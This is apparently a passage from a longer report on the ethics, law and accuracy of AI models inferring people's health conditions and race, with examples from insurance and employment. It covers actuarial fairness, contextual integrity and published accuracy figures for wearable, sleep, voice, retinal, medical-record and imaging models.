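*A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) defines a fair price as whatever the parties agree on when both are equally uncertain about the insured event. This is a better account of what an applicant can reasonably demand, and it does not depend on a true individual risk. Under this definition, if an insurer has used an AI model to analyze a woman's step counts and she has not seen the result, the two are no longer equally uncertain, and the price is unfair however accurate the model is. The insurer could fix this by showing her the estimate.

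#### Who should pay for bad luck

Defenders of accurate inference reply to the natural lottery argument that insurers are the wrong people to correct for bad luck. Heath (2007), in *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting*, rejects the three main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust. Private insurance works because everyone who joins expects to gain from it, and healthy people gain nothing by paying for misfortunes that have already happened to others. Heath writes elsewhere that regulating the market on the principle that they should pay is arguing "that there should not be a marketplace". Governments can help unlucky people through taxes instead.

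Pantin (2025) adds in *Premium Justice* that a general ban on pricing insurance by unchosen circumstances could hurt the people it was meant to help. He imagines poor families in modest houses beside a forest that often burns, and rich families who inherited mansions in a safe district. The ban would spare the poor families a wildfire surcharge, but it would also take away their discount for having cheap houses.

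However, a ban can target compensation more precisely than a tax scheme. Pantin reports Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham's argument that if insurers may not use genes that cause severe disease, other customers automatically cover roughly the extra cost of insuring carriers. A tax scheme would require officials to find the carriers and calculate what each is owed.

Daniels argues that in a country that guarantees everyone health care, low-risk people pay for high-risk people either way, and risk-based premiums only change how the bill is split between premiums and taxes. He and Heath disagree less than it first seems, because both would have society as a whole pay for bad luck. But Daniels, unlike Heath, thinks insurers may exclude high-risk people from health coverage only if another scheme actually covers them.

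Heath is equally unimpressed by the two main arguments for risk classification, which he says would give insurers far more freedom than most businesses have. Pantin makes a similar objection to the idea that all customers should cover their own costs. Some delivery companies charge a flat rate even though certain customers cost more to serve, and those who cost less have no right to a refund. Heath defends a limited right to underwrite. He accepts risk classification in general but allows specific exceptions where other important social goods are at stake.

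#### Sharing the benefits of insurance

Pantin's own argument for risk pricing is based on equality. He measures each customer's gain from insurance as the most they would have paid minus the price. Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 in medical costs this year, while David expects $3,500. Both would pay up to 25 percent more than their expected costs to avoid uncertainty, so Charles would pay up to $6,250 and David $4,375. At a flat price of $4,250, Charles gains $2,000 and David gains $125. If each pays his own expected cost, Charles gains $1,250 and David gains $875. The total gain is $2,125 either way, but risk pricing divides it more evenly.

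This follows from simple algebra. If a person with expected loss $L$ will pay up to $(1+r)L$, and two people's expected losses differ by $\Delta$, the gap between their gains is

$$(1+r)\Delta \ \text{at a flat price}, \qquad r\Delta \ \text{at risk-based prices.}$$

With $r = 0.25$ and $\Delta = \$1{,}500$, the gaps are $1,875 and $375. Pantin acknowledges that the argument works only if people with higher expected losses are also willing to pay more for insurance.

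The argument is clever, but it ignores the disadvantage Charles starts with. He gains more from a flat price because he is sicker, and before either man buys insurance he is already $1,500 a year worse off. Dividing the gains from insurance evenly leaves that gap in place. Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles compensation and would rather it came from the government. Risk pricing is much easier to defend if the government does compensate him. Otherwise Charles just pays more, and Pantin concedes that the case against risk pricing is strong where regulating insurers is the only feasible way to meet basic needs. O'Neill would count life insurance among the important cases. He calls it a "gateway" good because people often need it to get a mortgage, so someone who can't buy it may not be able to buy a home either.

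### What insurers and individuals can still claim

Actuarial fairness therefore fails as a basic moral principle, but insurers can still argue that risk pricing is efficient. Abraham points out in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* that the way insurers classify people affects how those people behave. When premiums reflect wildfire risk, for instance, fewer people buy houses beside forests and more owners clear brush. Risk pricing may also keep low-risk customers from leaving the pool, although economists disagree about how often they would otherwise leave.

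These reasons support some kinds of inference much better than others. A higher premium can lead someone to move house or give up smoking, but nobody can change their genes or ancestry. Insurers also don't need very fine distinctions to keep customers. David, who expects $3,500 in costs, still buys insurance at $4,250 because he values the security. Pantin concludes that rough risk classes are usually enough. Efficiency is therefore a reason to let insurers sort people to some extent, but a weak reason to have an AI model infer everything it can about a person's health from their step counts.

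Insurers and the people they insure also need different kinds of accuracy. Dixon and colleagues give figures for ovarian cancer based on a polygenic index, a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Women in the top 5 percent of scores have a lifetime risk of 2.1 percent, compared with an average of 1.6 percent. Among 10,000 such women, an insurer could expect about 210 cases instead of 160, a difference that might well be worth including in the price. But the score is of little use to any one of these women, whose chance of never getting the disease is 97.9 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for the average woman. Dixon and colleagues likewise say that a score may improve underwriting while revealing almost nothing about which individuals will fall ill.

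Errors also affect insurers and customers differently. If an insurer overcharges some customers and undercharges others by the same amount, its accounts still balance, but a woman who was overcharged because her week of flu looked like diabetes still loses money. Dixon and colleagues also describe carriers of certain variants of the MYBPC3 gene that can cause a disease of the heart muscle. Many carriers never develop the disease, yet some have reportedly faced insurance obstacles that the actuarial evidence did not justify.

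The woman with the fitness tracker has a much stronger claim to the estimate than an insurer does. Her claim doesn't depend on actuarial fairness, so objections to that principle don't weaken it. She can also check a doubtful estimate with a blood test, which an insurer usually doesn't do. If an insurer has already made an inference about her, she has good reason to demand to see it, because otherwise she can't show that it is wrong.

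Yet if a model tells her that she probably has diabetes, she may have to declare this the next time she applies for insurance. O'Neill describes the problem as a trilemma. A society can let both applicants and insurers see genetic risks, which leads to discrimination; keep the risks from both, which leaves people like Bill in ignorance; or give up the free market in life insurance and provide it at prices that do not depend on risk. O'Neill chooses the third option and accepts that people would have less choice of policy. Klitzman describes a milder arrangement, in which everyone could buy a modest amount of insurance without revealing genetic results, and insurers could ask for the results only from people who wanted more. Under either scheme, people could learn about their own risks without losing access to basic insurance.

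## The case for restricting what is done with an inference

Klitzman's scheme would let people learn their genetic risks but limit what insurers could do with the results. Some people would treat AI inference the same way. An estimate that a woman probably has diabetes could help her by leading to a blood test, or harm her if an employer uses it to deny her a promotion. Supporters of this approach would therefore restrict the estimate's use in promotion decisions and leave it available for her health.

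### Why lists of sensitive data fail

Many privacy laws give extra protection to listed categories of "sensitive" data. The idea began in European Union law, whose list includes health, genetic data, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) calls this approach "a dead end". A model that refuses whole categories of inference works from a similar list.

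Solove finds the categories of sensitive data arbitrary and their borders blurry, but his main objection is that sensitive facts can be inferred from other data. A law that protects only data that state a sensitive fact outright, such as a diagnosis, protects too little, because a company can use step counts or grocery receipts to find people with diabetes. Many laws therefore also protect data from which a sensitive fact can be inferred. Under these laws, step counts and grocery receipts count as health data, and nearly all other data will too as machine learning improves. Solove concludes that most organizations are already breaking these laws.

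He would match legal protections to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. Under this approach, step counts need little protection in a training plan but a lot in a file that a manager reads before deciding whom to promote.

Solove's argument works better against lists of protected data than against lists of forbidden conclusions. A developer could forbid its model to estimate whether a named person has diabetes without treating every step count as sensitive. But a list of forbidden conclusions can miss cases, because software can sort people for different treatment without using any recognizable concept, as Nissenbaum (2019) points out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. An employer could ask a model to rank staff by how many days they are likely to miss next year. The model might put the woman last because of her step counts without estimating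 whether she has diabetes. A ban on inferring illness might not cover that ranking, but a rule about what employers may consider in promotions would.

Banning a conclusion can also block good uses of it. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of Solow-Niederman's article, Ohm (2021) notes that inference can advance science as well as cause harm, and that it is hard to prevent the harm while permitting the science. Researchers might run the same diabetes model on thousands of records without names to find out where the disease goes undiagnosed. A rule about decisions would not restrict this research, because the researchers are not deciding anything about the people in the records.

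### The same estimate for a doctor and an employer

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the recipient matters so much. She argues that privacy requires only that personal information move in ways that fit the setting, not that it stay secret, because it has to move for people to get medical care, rent homes or borrow money.

Suppose the woman sends her diabetes estimate to her doctor. She is both the subject and the sender, the type of information is a possible illness, and the recipient is a doctor who receives it in confidence. If her employer gets the estimate instead, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient now has power over her pay, and she may not know that he has it. Asking only whether diabetes is sensitive would give the same answer in both cases.

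Norms can be wrong, so Nissenbaum also asks whether they deserve support. She starts with the interests of everyone affected and values such as fairness and autonomy. The employer has an interest in healthy staff, and people could argue at length about how to weigh it against the woman's interests. Nissenbaum thinks such arguments often leave out the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. The employer's access would therefore damage health care even if he gained more from the estimate than the woman lost. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

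The theory also covers estimates made from data that someone shared for another purpose. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's records, including step counts and weights, and uses them to predict customers' heart conditions. She rejects companies' usual assumption that the privacy terms for the original data also cover anything they infer from it. Her reason is that people expect information about heart disease to stay under medical confidentiality, even when an insurer can work it out from step counts.

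She even suggests that the stricter norms for pregnancy might also protect the purchases of vitamins and toiletries that reveal it. Taken literally, this would bring back Solove's problem, because almost every purchase reveals something. The idea is more workable as a rule about particular flows of data. A shop could still record that a customer bought vitamins but could not sell the record to a company that wants to find pregnant women.

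Controlling who receives information may not be enough, since a recipient can use it in several ways. An employer may need to know about an employee's diabetes to arrange breaks for her injections, but that doesn't entitle him to consider it when deciding on promotions. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of her theory, has urged her to add how information is used to the features that define an information flow. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get around limits on data sharing by buying the company that holds the data.

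### True predictions that insurers may not use

Solidarity is a reason to forbid some uses of a prediction even when it is correct. If a society wants people with unequal risks to share the cost of life insurance, it has to stop insurers from charging each person their full expected cost. It can still let doctors use the same predictions, because treating a patient according to her risk doesn't make her pay for that risk.

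Several countries have laws that stop life insurers from requesting genetic test results for policies below a set sum. Rensink and colleagues see this as a form of solidarity, since people often need life insurance to get a mortgage. In Britain, the limit for life insurance is £500,000. Prince (2018), in *Insurance Risk Classification in an Era of Genomics*, gives limits of £300,000 for critical illness cover and £30,000 a year for insurance against lost income.

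If a British man tests positive for the Huntington's mutation, his doctor can use the result to plan his care. An insurer may not use it if he applies for £200,000 of life insurance, but may if he applies for £600,000. The prediction is equally accurate in each case. The limit lets him buy enough life insurance to cover a modest mortgage on ordinary terms, but doesn't make other customers subsidize a very large policy for someone who knows he will probably die early.

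Those customers do pay something, though Dixon and colleagues think the amount may be small. They think the total cost of insurance could also rise, and they want a public process to decide which genetic risks people should bear themselves and which they should share. One starting point would be to keep insurance as cheap as possible overall, with specific exemptions. Another would be to make sure people with the most serious genetic conditions can still get cover on reasonable terms.

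Restrictions on use can also be too broad. Dixon and colleagues mention life insurers that use polygenic scores to encourage customers to take their medication. A ban on any use by insurers would end these programs, whereas a ban on using the scores for pricing or acceptance would not. The narrower ban lets insurers keep the scores, however, so it needs much closer supervision.

Conley (2019) would go further for long-term care insurance, which pays for help when people can no longer look after themselves. At least 15 million Americans already had access to their own genome-wide data when he wrote, and he sees no way to stop them from calculating their risks and buying insurance accordingly. He therefore opposes banning insurers from seeing the information, and would instead make the insurance compulsory, forbid insurers to charge people different prices, and subsidize those who can't afford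 it. An insurer could then know that a customer was likely to develop dementia, but the knowledge wouldn't affect her premium. This policy restricts only how the information is used, and it depends entirely on legislation. An AI developer can't make insurance compulsory, so its model has to work with whatever rules insurers already face.

### The policy of rational discrimination

A country can allow predictions but require proof that they work. Under a policy called rational discrimination, insurers may use only those genetic tests that meet scientific, clinical and actuarial standards. Prince recommends this policy as a compromise between a complete ban and letting insurers choose their own tests.

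For example, a 2010 draft by the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for US states, would have required an insurer to document that a genetic test measures the gene correctly, that the result is clinically meaningful, and that it is associated with a higher risk of illness and death. Actuarial standards also require that any difference in premiums reflect a material difference in expected cost. A test could detect a variant perfectly and still fail to meet these requirements because the variant hardly affects how long people live.

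All US states already require insurers to have some actuarial justification for treating applicants differently. But insurers mostly judge the evidence themselves, and Prince doubts that state regulators have the resources to investigate every characteristic in detail. She also doesn't think competition will prevent misuse, since insurers are under pressure to divide customers ever more finely to attract the low-risk ones. Rational discrimination adds outside scrutiny, as in Britain, where a government committee had to approve each predictive test before insurers could use it for policies above the limits. The committee approved only the test for Huntington's disease in life insurance, and by the time Prince wrote, insurers had not submitted a new application in more than a decade.

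Other countries made less progress. An Australian inquiry recommended independent review in 2003, but the government later disbanded the responsible body without introducing the review. The American draft was weaker, since it would only have required insurers to file their evidence for public inspection. The commission never adopted the draft's insurance section.

Whether a test is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Prince argues that imprecise genetic tests may help patients who are weighing treatments but are generally not economical for insurers. By contrast, Conley argues that polygenic scores could save an insurer with thousands of customers millions of dollars, even though, like the ovarian cancer score, they reveal little about any one person. Regulators therefore can't approve a prediction once for every purpose. When the British government reviewed its code in 2023,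 it considered how useful a test is for characterizing risk, how many people take it, how severely the condition affects them, and whether they can reduce the risk.

Even an approved prediction can lead to unfair treatment. Rensink and colleagues imagine a forecast that a carrier of the Huntington's mutation will fall ill between the ages of 48 and 53. They warn that insurers may protect themselves by assuming the earliest age, so a regulator would need to check both the forecast's accuracy and how insurers apply it. Requiring discrimination to be rational only stops insurers from acting on poor evidence. It doesn't help people whose high risk is well established, which is why Britain combined this requirement with limits based on the size of the policy.

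An AI model's estimate from step counts would need the same kind of approval before an insurer could use it. A chatbot's one-off guess from a few pasted messages would almost certainly not get approval, because nobody could show how often such guesses are right.

### What this position asks of a model

A model that follows this approach considers who is asking, whom the estimate is about and what the person asking will do with it, instead of applying a fixed list of forbidden traits. It would tell a woman what her own step counts suggest about her diabetes risk and recommend a blood test, but it would refuse to give her employer the same estimate for a promotion decision. It could still explain to either of them how step counts relate to diabetes in general, since that reveals nothing about a particular employee.

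The purpose of an inference is sometimes clear, as when a hospital has set up the model for its doctors, or a user uploads a spreadsheet of named employees and asks which of them will be expensive to insure. Other requests need more judgment. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity* (2024) offers researchers a nine-step procedure, with the flow of fitness-tracker data into health care as its worked example. The first five steps describe the flow and the norms that govern it, and the other four evaluate it against wider social, moral and political values. Researchers can spend months on this, but a chatbot has to make a rough version of the same judgment within one conversation, mostly from facts the user supplies.

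### Users who lie about their purpose

If the employer falsely claims the step counts are his own and the model accepts the claim, a rule about purpose does not protect the woman.

Supporters can reply that the main restriction applies to the employer. If the law forbids him to consider diabetes in promotions, he breaks it whether or not he deceived a chatbot to get the estimate. Developers can also check some users' identities, for instance by offering certain functions only to hospitals under contract. And a model that bases its answers on users' stated purposes will stop people who are careless or don't realize they are doing anything wrong.

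These replies are reasonable, but they don't help much when the harm is severe and no law covers it. Someone who asks whether a named acquaintance has HIV could do great damage with the answer, and could easily lie about being a worried friend. The model should refuse such a request unless it has good evidence of a legitimate purpose. This partly concedes the point to people who want to refuse whole categories of inference, but the refusal still depends on whom the estimate is about. The model could help a user who asks about his own risk of HIV.

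### Estimates that spread

An estimate made for a good purpose may reach other people. The person who asked for it might forward it to a relative, or an insurer might buy the company that stores their conversations. Preventing the inference would avoid this.

A restriction on use still applies after an inference has leaked. An insurer barred from pricing on an inferred illness may not use the estimate, whether it came from a data broker or from the customer herself. But such restrictions work better for formal decisions than for informal ones. A regulator can inspect an insurer's pricing formula. A manager who has read that an employee probably has diabetes can't forget it, and he can easily give another reason for promoting someone else. US lawmakers seem to have recognized this problem, since their law on genetic discrimination forbids employers and health insurers to collect genetic information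 as well as to use it.

An estimate can cause harm without affecting any decision. If a colleague spreads it around the office, the woman may feel humiliated even though nobody denies her anything. Rules for insurers and employers don't cover gossip, so this position needs limits on who may receive an estimate as well as on what they may do with it.

### Rules that act after the harm

Rules about use often depend on the injured person to notice and complain. A woman who misses a promotion because of an inference may never find out, and if she does, a court can't give her back the years she spent in the lower job.

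*Genetic discrimination by Australian insurance companies*, a survey of consumers, reports that insurers could reject people or charge them more because of a genetic test only if they had an actuarial or other reasonable justification. They also had to consider anything that lowered the risk, such as preventive surgery. But a woman who has had the surgery and is still rejected may not know whether the insurer took it into account, so she may not realize she has grounds to complain.

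Some restrictions can take effect before anyone proves harm. A regulator can require approval before an insurer uses a prediction, as Britain did, and can inspect pricing systems without waiting for a complaint. Citron and Solove (2021), in *Privacy Harms*, argue that many privacy lawsuits shouldn't require proof of harm, because harm is often irrelevant to the lawsuit's purpose. If the purpose is to deter companies, a court could penalize an employer for screening staff for diabetes even if nobody had yet lost a promotion.

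A restriction on use would still depend on someone discovering the screening. A model that declines the employer's request gives him no estimate to misuse, even if the woman never learns that he asked.

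## How accurate the inferences are

The case for letting models answer and any rule that lets insurers use only predictions that work both depend on how accurate the models' estimates are. Researchers have measured how well models infer traits from movement, sleep, voices, scans, medical records and ordinary posts. Their headline figures summarize performance across many people and can make the estimate for any one person look more accurate than it is.

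Most of the health studies report an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

### Step counts

Wu and colleagues trained StepFM on a week of minute-by-minute step counts from each of about 14,000 Americans, who wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a national health survey between 2011 and 2014. This training used no health data. The model learned to forecast the next hour's steps and to summarize habits, such as how much a person's days differ. The researchers then froze the model and trained a small add-on for each of 21 conditions, using participants' answers to the survey's health questionnaires.

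The AUROC was 0.85 for diabetes and 0.83 for heart failure and stroke, but only 0.66 for depression and 0.65 for chronic bronchitis. The mean was 0.73. With just one day of step data, the mean was 0.69.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method far older than deep learning, reached a mean of 0.71 when Wu and colleagues gave it 99 features calculated from the same step counts, such as daily totals and time spent sitting. Most of the information is therefore available to anyone with a spreadsheet and some training in statistics. The models in the comparison also tended to do well and badly on the same conditions. This suggests that accuracy depends mainly on how closely a disease is tied to walking, and that a more advanced model won't make step counts a good test for depression.

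StepFM did worse on an earlier round of the survey, from 2005 and 2006, when participants wore the sensor at the waist. Its AUROC for diabetes fell to 0.76 and its mean AUROC to 0.68, even though the researchers trained new add-ons on that round's data. In a British study of 72 people, it scored 0.79 for depression but only 0.48 for cognitive impairment, where it did no better than guessing. With so few participants, either score could be far from the true value.

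Wu and colleagues compared StepFM with other models that read movement or body signals, but not with an estimate based on age and sex alone. Since old age affects both walking and illness, part of the 0.85 may come from the model estimating people's ages. Employers already know their staff's ages, and the study doesn't show how much step counts would add to that.

### What an AUROC of 0.85 means for one person

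The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't reflect how common the illness is. In most real groups, healthy people far outnumber ill ones, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Suppose that the scores of people with a condition and of people without it both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and that the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The gap between one random score from each group then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

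$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.47.

Someone who wants to act on the scores has to choose a threshold and flag everyone above it. If the threshold lets through 10 percent of healthy people, it sits 1.28 standard deviations above their average. That is 0.18 below the average for people with the condition, and about 57 percent of them score higher. The chance that a flagged person has the condition is

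$$P = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of all people who have the condition, $s$ is the share of them whom the model flags (here 0.57) and $f$ is the false alarm rate (here 0.10).

In a group of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have diabetes, the model would flag 573 of the people with diabetes and 900 of the 9,000 without it. Only 39 percent of the 1,473 people flagged would have the disease, and the model would miss 427 people who have it.

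Rare conditions are much harder to infer. About 1 percent of the survey participants reported emphysema, a lung disease for which StepFM's AUROC was 0.80. In a group of 10,000 people, at the same false alarm rate of 10 percent, the model would flag 46 of the 100 people with emphysema and 990 of the 9,900 without it. About 4 percent of the flagged people would have the disease.

The table repeats the calculation for several cases, each with 10,000 people and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

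| AUROC | Share with the condition | Flagged, have it | Flagged, don't have it | Chance that a flagged person has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (diabetes, main test) | 10% | 573 | 900 | 39% |
| 0.76 (diabetes, earlier survey) | 10% | 389 | 900 | 30% |
| 0.66 (depression) | 10% | 243 | 900 | 21% |
| 0.80 (emphysema) | 1% | 46 | 990 | 4% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but misses more people who have the condition. If the diabetes model wrongly flagged only 1 percent of healthy people, about 68 percent of those it flagged would have diabetes, but it would find fewer than 200 of the 1,000 people with the disease.

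A 39 percent chance of diabetes is a good reason for the woman with the fitness tracker to have a blood test, but it doesn't justify her employer treating her as diabetic, since she probably isn't. A life insurer could still find the flags useful, because the diabetes rate among the 1,473 flagged people is nearly four times the usual rate. If it charged them all more, though, it would overcharge 900 of them.

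### Sleep recordings and smartwatches

A night in a sleep clinic produces far more data than a week of step tracking. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, a model trained on 585,000 hours of recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from about 65,000 people. The researchers matched Stanford patients' recordings to their medical records and counted only diagnoses that first appeared more than a week after the night in the clinic. Unlike StepFM, which mostly estimates what people already know about themselves, SleepFM therefore forecasts later diagnoses.

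Thapa and colleagues tested SleepFM's predictions of 1,041 conditions on 5,019 patients whose data had not been used to train it. Its C-index was at least 0.75 for 130 of the conditions. The C-index, which is closely related to the AUROC, measures how often a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients falls ill first. SleepFM's C-index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.89 for Parkinson's disease.

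They also built a comparison model that used only each patient's age, sex, body-mass index and race or ethnicity. For diseases of the heart and circulation, its average AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.79 for SleepFM. For neurological diseases, the figures were 0.62 and 0.72. A life insurer usually knows an applicant's age and sex and can ask about weight, so it would learn only a little more about her risk of heart disease from a sleep recording, but it could learn a good deal more about her risk of neurological disease. These results come mostly from patients referred for suspected sleep disorders, and SleepFM may do worse among people who sleep well.

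Results from consumer devices are similar. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) present SensorFM, a Google model trained on a trillion minutes of unlabeled sensor data from five million people. They tested it on 13,985 other people, with 30 tasks covering conditions such as heart disease, insulin resistance and mental health. SensorFM beat a model that used only demographic facts on 24 of the tasks and did no better on the other six.

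Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, released phone and watch data from 11,894 people so that outsiders could test such models. They found that carefully tuned older methods remained highly competitive with the new ones. They also warned against treating their health tests as diagnosis, screening or forecasting. Participants reported their own illnesses but not when a doctor had diagnosed them, so a model may detect the effects of treatment, or of people knowing they are ill. The same warning applies to StepFM's questionnaire labels.

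These are all specialized models, and a general chatbot given a table of step counts lacks their training. Narayanswamy and colleagues tested how much this matters by having Google's Gemini write health summaries for 31 real people. Four clinicians judged the summaries safer and more personal when Gemini had access to SensorFM's predictions than when it interpreted the sensor data itself. The summaries that used SensorFM's predictions were statistically no worse than ones based on true measurements. A chatbot on its own is therefore likely to be less accurate than the published figures suggest, but a developer can make up much of the difference by connecting it to a specialized model.

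### Voices and eyes

Depression is hard to detect from step counts but seems easier to detect from speech. *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features* describes a study of new mothers in China. A model used recordings made before the women left hospital to predict which of them would screen positive for depression six weeks later, with an AUROC of 0.86. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 105 studies in which speech models correctly flagged 84 percent of people with depression and wrongly flagged 17 percent of those without it. If one in ten people screened had depression, about 35 percent of those flagged by such a model would have it.

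Accuracy also depends heavily on whom researchers compare. *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms* reports an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting symptoms among call-center operators a month ahead. An earlier Japanese system reached 0.97, but it used recordings of patients with diagnosed major depression. Telling severely ill people from healthy ones is easier than sorting a workforce in which most people are somewhere in between. An employer or insurer would face the harder task.

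Many of these studies are also small. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) noted in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* that earlier work was mainly feasibility and pilot studies. They tested a speech model at a US company that both insures and treats patients. For diabetes, Assadi, Oreskovic and colleagues (2025) analyzed the voices of 78 adults in *Optimizing Voice Sample Quantity and Recording Settings*. Half had type 2 diabetes, so the share of flags that are correct would be far higher in that group than in the general public.

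It is easier to detect a disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, than to forecast it. Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. According to *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*, a model that detected existing damage reached an AUROC of 0.99 on two sets of images. Another model, which predicted who would develop the damage within two years, scored 0.79 on patients like those it was trained on and 0.70 on an outside group for whom it had only one photograph of a single area.

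Models are usually less accurate at inferring the health of the rest of the body from retinal photographs than at detecting damage in the eye itself. *Multi-task deep learning for predicting metabolic syndrome from retinal fundus images* cites AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82 for cardiovascular risk factors, and *The Underutilized Ocular Fundus in Emergency Departments* cites 0.77 to 0.90 for stroke. According to *Evolution of Oculomics*, models can also infer a patient's age and sex from these photographs, which eye specialists can't do. As with step counts, models may appear to detect heart risk partly because they detect age. Retinal photographs also require a special camera, so mainly opticians, hospitals and anyone who obtains their files could make these inferences.

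### Medical records

Past diagnoses should be among the best predictors of future ones. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design behind ChatGPT to predict a person's next illness the way a language model predicts the next word. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It uses each person's diagnoses, their age at each diagnosis, and their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

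Delphi-2M's AUROC averaged 0.76 across hundreds of diseases, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Those figures compare people of the same sex and similar age, so the higher rate of illness among old people doesn't raise them, which makes the test harder than StepFM's. When the researchers applied the model unchanged to 1.9 million Danes, it scored 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. A single blood marker predicted diabetes better than the model did.

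The researchers also compared Delphi-2M's accuracy for groups with its accuracy for individuals. They gave it more than 63,000 participants' records up to age 60 and had it simulate one possible future for each person. Disease rates between ages 70 and 75 in the simulated population closely matched the real ones. But only 17 percent of the simulated diagnoses for the first year were correct for the individual, and this fell to below 14 percent after 20 years. Predictions based on age and sex alone were right 12 to 13 percent of the time.

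A model can be nearly right about how many people will develop each disease but mostly wrong about which people will. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that chance strongly affects Delphi-2M's predictions and that each person's record is compatible with a range of outcomes. They suggest that insurers, among other organizations, might use such models to estimate totals for whole regions or groups. But Delphi-2M produces those totals by adding up individual predictions, which an insurer could also look at.

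Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned reflect how records were collected. UK Biobank lacks hospital records for some participants and family doctors' records for others. Hospitals diagnose nearly all cases of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, and Delphi-2M predicts it at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. A person could therefore receive a high risk score partly because of which source supplied her records.

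### Race in medical scans

AI models can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed this by testing models on data from other hospitals as well as those that supplied the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and was 0.81 for mammograms. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity even from vital signs.

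Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the models were using to detect race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. The models could still detect race when the researchers blurred the X-rays or added noise to them, and one ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the result.

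Later studies suggest that the models' success depends on the circumstances in which hospitals take the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models that estimated age and sex remained accurate at other institutions, but models that estimated race did not, and they seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients. *RadDiff* (2026) trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, examined the images it classified most confidently, and also attributes the classifier's success largely to non-biological factors.

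James Zou, a data scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables* (2023), suggests two possible examples of such factors. People of one race may live near a particular hospital and share the illnesses common there, or the staff in one imaging room may hold patients at a different angle. This can't be the full explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues' models still worked when trained on images from one hospital and one type of machine. The cue is still in dispute, and it may vary by type of scan.

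Whatever the cue is, these models don't measure genetic ancestry. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. Ancestry concerns whom a person descends from, and it varies by degrees. Zou points out that standard forms group people of South Asian and East Asian descent together as "Asian". A model that correctly predicts that label has predicted which box a patient ticked, and two patients who ticked it may share little recent ancestry. In *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded from the pigment in people's eyes that ethnicity is not biology.

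An accurate guess about race is a poor guide to a person's genes. Even in the populations where sickle cell disease is most common, most people don't carry the gene, so a model could identify every patient's race correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it labeled as carriers. But the guess can do harm, because the model has learned to predict the social category, which is what someone who wants to discriminate by race cares about.

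### Ordinary posts

Language models can infer personal details from text without being specially trained to do so. In one example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred from a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn" that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

In the first comprehensive study of this ability, Staab and colleagues asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, income and occupation, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95 percent. The model cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took far less time.

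The researchers did not know the true answers, so they read the profiles themselves, recorded what they could infer and scored how certain they were. The 85 percent therefore measures how often the model agreed with careful readers, who could also see which forums the comments came from and look things up online. The researchers had chosen forums likely to reveal personal details, but could still label only 1,184 of 4,160 possible attributes, or 28 percent. The result shows that a model can replace a skilled human investigator, but not that it can infer 85 percent of what there is to know about a typical Reddit user.

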